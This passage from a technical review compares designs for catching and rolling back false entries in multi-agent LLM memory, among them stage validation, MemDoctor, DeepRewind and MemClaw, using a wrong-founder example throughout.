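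But in 60 of the 68 runs with contradicting evidence, an agent already had that evidence in its input and did not use it. A wider view would have helped only if it had brought the evidence to an agent more likely to use it, and it could also have spread the false belief to more agents.

Hirsch and colleagues removed the researchers' notes from the AI-Q orchestrator's input, replaced them with the page extracts they were based on, and ran the system on 50 tasks. The share of claims that their citations supported rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, while a score for overall report quality barely changed (52.6 and 52.4). But the standard errors on the two percentages are about 4 points each, so the gain could be due to chance. Keeping the notes and telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information gave almost the same share of supported claims, 69.6%.

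These percentages also measure only whether a cited source supports a claim, so a true, well-cited statement about the wrong Martin Hale would still count as correct.

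## Trials of stage checks, lineage records and rollback

Agents often ignore evidence that an earlier entry is wrong, and warnings in the prompt do little to change this. Some teams have therefore let the program around the model decide what enters the record, what each stage reads and what to undo later. Four of these designs keep a shared record. Most of their tests start from a fault that a program can detect, such as a missing field or a source that contradicts an entry, but the Tarn Optics pool has no fault of that kind.

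### Declared inputs and validated outputs

*Structured State Management for Agentic Data Pipelines* (Asthana, DeLuca and Patel, 2026) describes a pipeline with selective reading, in which each stage declares the earlier outputs it needs and the format of its own output.

1. The program gives the stage its declared inputs and nothing else.
2. The model writes an output, and a validator compares it with the declared format.
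3. If the output passes, the program saves it where later stages can read it.
4. If it fails, the same stage tries again with the same inputs and the error message.
5. If the retries run out, the program stops and shows a person the failed output. The person can correct it and resume from that point.

In the main test, GPT-4 had to work out why a payment service had run out of memory. The researchers compared a single call, five stages in a fixed order, and the same five stages with validation. They ran each design ten times and simulated a failure in which stage 3 left out a required field.

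| | Single call | Fixed order | With validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in a normal run | 904 | 2,553 | 2,716 |
| Extra tokens to recover | 904 | 1,632 | 436 |

The fixed pipeline reran stages 3 to 5, whereas validation caught the fault before stages 4 and 5 had run. Validation saved about 1,200 tokens per failure and added about 160 to a normal run, so it reduces total token use if at least one run in seven fails. Without simulated faults, 2 of 100 stage outputs failed validation, or roughly one five-stage run in ten. On this task, the validated pipeline never uses fewer tokens than a single call. Even if every run failed once, it would use 3,152 tokens and the single call 1,808.

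All three designs found the right cause every time, so the test can't show whether validation makes answers more accurate. It also gives little evidence about long inputs, because a 904-token call could contain only a tiny part of the task's 84,000 records.

A format check would accept "name: Martin Hale, occupation: architect". Models now produce well-formed output far more reliably than correct output. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested 21 models that nearly always followed the required format, but the best got only 83.0% of the values right on text. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib et al., 2026) also found many wrong values in output that had passed validation, especially when models extracted data or answered questions about company policy.

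Enforcing a format can hide errors. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) reports that, in a test of small models, enforcing a format raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were well-formed but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. A later stage would have rejected some of the malformed answers, but these have no format error to trigger a rejection.

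To catch the wrong founder, the format would have to require a source passage that links this Martin Hale to Tarn Optics. A program or a second model would then have to open the source and confirm that the passage is there and supports stage 1's reading of it. Declared inputs could also hide the error, as predecessor-only reading would, if the review stage declared only the year. They help once somebody has found the mistake, because they show that stage 2 read the founder's entry and stage 3 read the university's. The program can use them to determine that correcting stage 1 requires rerunning every later stage.

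### Tracing a wrong answer to its stage

*MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant that answers questions about earlier conversations containing text and images. The assistant writes records, updates them, retrieves some and answers, with a separate stage for each step. This setup is narrower than a shared pool because one model runs every stage and the answer stage normally sees only six records.

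With a 4-billion-parameter model, the assistant got 467 of 1,711 questions wrong. The researchers replaced each stage's output with a correct one and checked whether the final answer became correct. This gives stronger evidence of cause than reading a log. They traced 394 failures this way, and 62% began before the answer stage: 34% in retrieval, 18% in writing and 10% in updating.

A model that reads the whole record tends to attribute the error to the wrong stage. In an early version, a larger model received the full traces of 215 failures, with no feedback except that each answer was wrong. It attributed the error to the answer stage in 74% of its first diagnoses. The resulting repairs recovered 32% of the failures that weren't yes-or-no questions, barely more than the 31% recovered by answering again step by step. A version that checked one stage at a time recovered 60%, though it presumably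 made more calls.

The finished system, MemDoctor, works backwards from the answer.

1. The model lists up to four facts that the question needs and names a retrieved record that states each one. If the facts are all there but lead to a different answer, the answer stage is at fault.
2. It looks for missing facts in records that the search ranked too low to retrieve.
3. It looks for facts still missing in earlier versions of the records, in case an update removed them.
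4. If no version states a fact correctly, it blames the writing stage and rewrites the record from the original conversation.

The program accepts a diagnosis only if the cited evidence is in memory. It then repairs that stage and reruns the question, for up to three rounds.

In the main test nobody told the system which answers were wrong, so it had to check all of them. It corrected 94 of the 467 wrong answers (20%) and spoiled 44 of the 1,244 right ones (3.5%), raising accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6%. As with deleting suspect messages, the benefit depends on how many errors there are. At these rates, the repair would lower the accuracy of a system that got fewer than about 15% of its answers wrong.

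It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from locating the stage. Jiang and colleagues added MemDoctor to two other memory systems and compared it with Reflexion, which reviews the answer and searches again without naming a stage. On 195 questions from one benchmark, MemDoctor raised the two systems' scores by 7.7 and 4.1 points, while Reflexion raised them by 4.6 and 2.1. On the 1,711 questions, MemDoctor raised both scores by 1.5 points, while Reflexion raised them by 0.9 and 2.0.

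Planted errors resemble the Tarn Optics case more closely. The researchers made 133 changes, each replacing a fact in the stored records with a plausible wrong value. After these changes, 45% of the answers became wrong, compared with 2% after a harmless rewording. Of those wrong answers, 97% quoted an altered record as evidence. The share of answers that became wrong was 68 points above the control when no other record held the fact, compared with 10 points when another record did. Without feedback, the model detected no error in two thirds of the failures these wrong values caused.

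MemDoctor would probably miss the wrong founder for the same reason. Its first check would look for a record that names the founder, find entry 1 and count the fact as confirmed. To fix the error, it would need both an outside signal that 1962 is wrong and the page that stage 1 read. Rewriting entry 1 from that page would help if stage 1 had misread the page, but would repeat the mistake if the page was about the architect.

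### Withdrawing a conclusion and what rests on it

The snooker agent accepted a match too early and then planned its searches around it. *DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer to Open Deep Research, an open-source research agent, to try to prevent this. The layer keeps a graph of sources, claims, competing hypotheses, plans and draft passages, with links showing which items support or depend on others.

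Before the agent accepts a conclusion, GPT-4o predicts how the graph would change, and the program calculates a risk:

risk = (κ + λ + γ)/3 × (1 − *TC*).

κ is how far the conclusion narrows the set of competing hypotheses, λ is the share of the evidence that contradicts it, and γ is the effort of redoing the work that would depend on it. *TC* is the estimated chance that later research would expose a contradiction. All four run from 0 to 1. The program blocks the conclusion if the risk is above 0.35, or if the evidence for and against it is nearly balanced. The agent can then keep searching.

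Once the agent has accepted a conclusion, the program watches for strong evidence against it from a reliable source. To weigh this evidence, it multiplies each source's reliability by the strength of its link to the claim and adds up the results, giving *S* for the supporting evidence and *C* for the contradicting evidence. Leaving aside a constant for the starting belief,

belief = 1/(1 + e^(*C* − *S*)).

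If the belief falls below 0.5, the program withdraws the conclusion and any justification that serves only that conclusion. It marks dependent plans and drafts as out of date and keeps findings that have other support. None of these steps needs another model call.

The hypothesis-switching test is meant to test this rollback. It sets up two rival answers, A and B, and plants early evidence for A with a reliability of 0.8 and a strength of 0.75. As soon as the agent commits to A, the program adds evidence against A and for B, with a reliability of 0.95 and a strength of 0.9. If there is no other evidence, *S* is 0.60, *C* is 0.855 and the belief in A is 0.44, so the program withdraws A. But if a second page had repeated the case for A, *S* would be 1.20 and the belief 0.59, and the program would keep A even if that page had been copied from the first.

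Abaskohi and colleagues describe this test but give no separate results for it. The closest results are from a test where GPT-4o ranked five possible answers and the agent started from the least plausible. Later evidence overturned 46.4% of the conclusions that the ordinary agent accepted and 20.2% of those accepted with DeepRewind. In another test, the researchers planted early evidence against a proposition. With DeepRewind, the share of runs that avoided adopting the planted position without independent support rose from 38.2% to 76.0%.

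They also tested the parts separately. Each cell gives recall, the share of the reference findings that appear in the final report, for two benchmarks of 100 tasks.

| | Recall (%) | Accepted conclusions later overturned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 16.2 and 13.8 | 31.7 |
| Rollback only | 17.8 and 15.4 | 31.2 |
| Blocking only | 19.0 and 16.5 | 14.5 |
| Both | 19.6 and 17.1 | 13.1 |

Most of the benefit came from blocking risky conclusions. Adding rollback raised recall by another 0.6 points, about as much as recall varied between repeated runs. The last column counts only conclusions that met strong counter-evidence later in the same run, so a false conclusion that the system never investigates further counts as sound. Recall is a better measure of truth because it compares the report with findings the benchmark's authors had established.

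The founder's entry would probably get past the block. If stage 1 has found no source that contradicts it, λ is 0. Even with κ and γ at their maximum of 1, the program's default *TC* of 0.5 gives a risk of 0.33, just under the limit. Rollback then depends on a later stage opening a page about Tarn Optics, but stages 2 and 3 search only for the architect and Westmere. The design would need a planned search for evidence against the identification, and a way to tell copied sources from independent ones.

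### Rollback when the false entry is already known

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested rollback more directly in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*. They took 150 failed tasks in shopping, travel and customer support and told each repair method which stored entries were false. Their own method follows recorded dependencies forward from those entries, keeps any step that has other support, and reruns only the affected steps that lead to the answer. The other methods let an LLM plan the repair or reran nearly every step.

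| Repair | Answers right after repair | Still right when asked again | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun affected steps | 128 of 150 | 94 of 150 | 5.7 |
| LLM plans the repair | 116 of 150 | 102 of 150 | 9.8 |
| Rerun nearly everything | 126 of 150 | 117 of 150 | 24.0 |

For the middle column, the researchers repeated the user's last request in a fresh session with the repaired store. Following the dependencies did worst of the three on this stricter test, so it often fixed the answer without fully fixing the store.

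The rule for keeping entries may be too loose, because it keeps a step if at least one of its sources is unaffected, even if that source supports only part of what the step claims. Of 143 stored entries that might have inherited an error, 141 counted as supported, and the method removed none of the 143. Almost all of the method's effect came from deleting the named false entries and rerunning steps.

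*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) uses a stricter rollback rule. It proves that the rollback removes every belief that depended on the false premise, unless the belief has a new justification without it, and keeps all independent beliefs. But the proof covers only recorded dependencies, so if an agent uses an entry without citing it, the rollback can't trace that dependency.

In the Tarn Optics pool, neither method would identify entry 1 as false on its own. Once someone had identified it, either method would work well, because Westmere and 1962 both depend on entry 1 and have no other link to the question.

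### Scope, lineage and replacement in a live store

MemClaw is a commercial service that gives many agents a shared long-term memory, rather than a pool for one run. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026), written by MemClaw's builders, describes three controls. Each entry has a scope that limits which agents may read it, and a lineage that names its writer and can name the entry it came from. The third control, supersession, marks an old entry as outdated when a new entry about the same thing contradicts it.

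They tested the live service with their own program, ArgusFleet. All the tests concern correct record-keeping, and none checks whether an entry is true.

- **Scope.** An agent could at first fetch an entry belonging to another group if it had the entry's identifier. The builders fixed this, and in a repeat test all 36 such requests failed. Searches limited to the agent's own group had still returned another group's secrets in 72 of 164 attempts before the fix, which covered only fetching by identifier.
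- **Lineage.** The program wrote 50 chains of four entries, each naming the one before it. The service reproduced every chain with the right writers.
- **Supersession.** The program wrote pairs of contradictory facts. In all 90 cases where the service accepted both, the newer entry replaced the older one. But it refused 206 of the 400 writes, mostly because they looked like duplicates.

The lineage result shows that the service stores links faithfully, but the test program supplied every link. Real agents may omit links, as Qwen's agents did in the shared-memory benchmark. With complete links, a reader could trace 1962 back to entry 1 and see that the whole answer rests on one identification. Rejecting that identification would still require a check against an outside source. Xie and colleagues combined lineage with such a check. A gate on source types, as in the admission policies that Li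 and colleagues tested, would at least check what kind of source supported entry 1.

A newer entry supersedes an older one whether or not it is true. If one agent stored the physicist and another later stored the architect, the service would mark the right founder as outdated. If the architect were stored first, the correction might be rejected as a duplicate, because "The founder of Tarn Optics is Martin Hale, the physicist" differs from the false entry by one word and the duplicate check runs before the contradiction check. Margalit and colleagues propose running the contradiction check first for entries with structured fields. That wouldn't be enough here, because both entries would have "Martin Hale" in the founder field. The store would also need a separate identifier for each person.

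Replacing entry 1 would also leave Westmere and 1962 in place unless something followed the links. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) finds that existing agent memories update one fact without re-evaluating the facts that depend on it. ArgusFleet didn't test what happens to entries derived from a superseded one.

### Comparing the costs

The four designs did different tasks with different models, so their costs are only roughly comparable.

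| Design | Model calls | Delay | Good material lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared inputs and validation | 5 per run, as in the fixed pipeline | 28.8 seconds per run, compared with 22.8 for the fixed pipeline and 10.4 for a single call | Not measured |
| MemDoctor | Extra calls on every question, total not given | Not given | 44 of 1,244 right answers spoiled |
| DeepRewind | 4.8 extra per task | 14% longer | Share of sound conclusions blocked not given |
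| MemClaw | Not given | Typical write 1.8 seconds, slowest 1% over 19 seconds | 206 of 400 test writes refused |

The last column matters most for a shared record but has the weakest data. MemClaw's figure overstates the problem for ordinary use, since the test sentences were unusually alike and some of the refused writes were exact duplicates. When DeepRewind blocks a true conclusion, the agent only has to search more if it later accepts the conclusion, but the finding is lost if it never reaches the report. Recall was higher with blocking, which suggests that these losses were smaller than the gains.

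These figures exclude the search for outside evidence about the founder, which every design would need in order to catch the error. A check directly after stage 1, as in the earlier example, would also stop some correct identifications. With declared inputs, the program would rerun only stage 1 after such a false alarm, because nothing else would have used its output yet. If the same check ran at the end, all four stages would have to be rerun.
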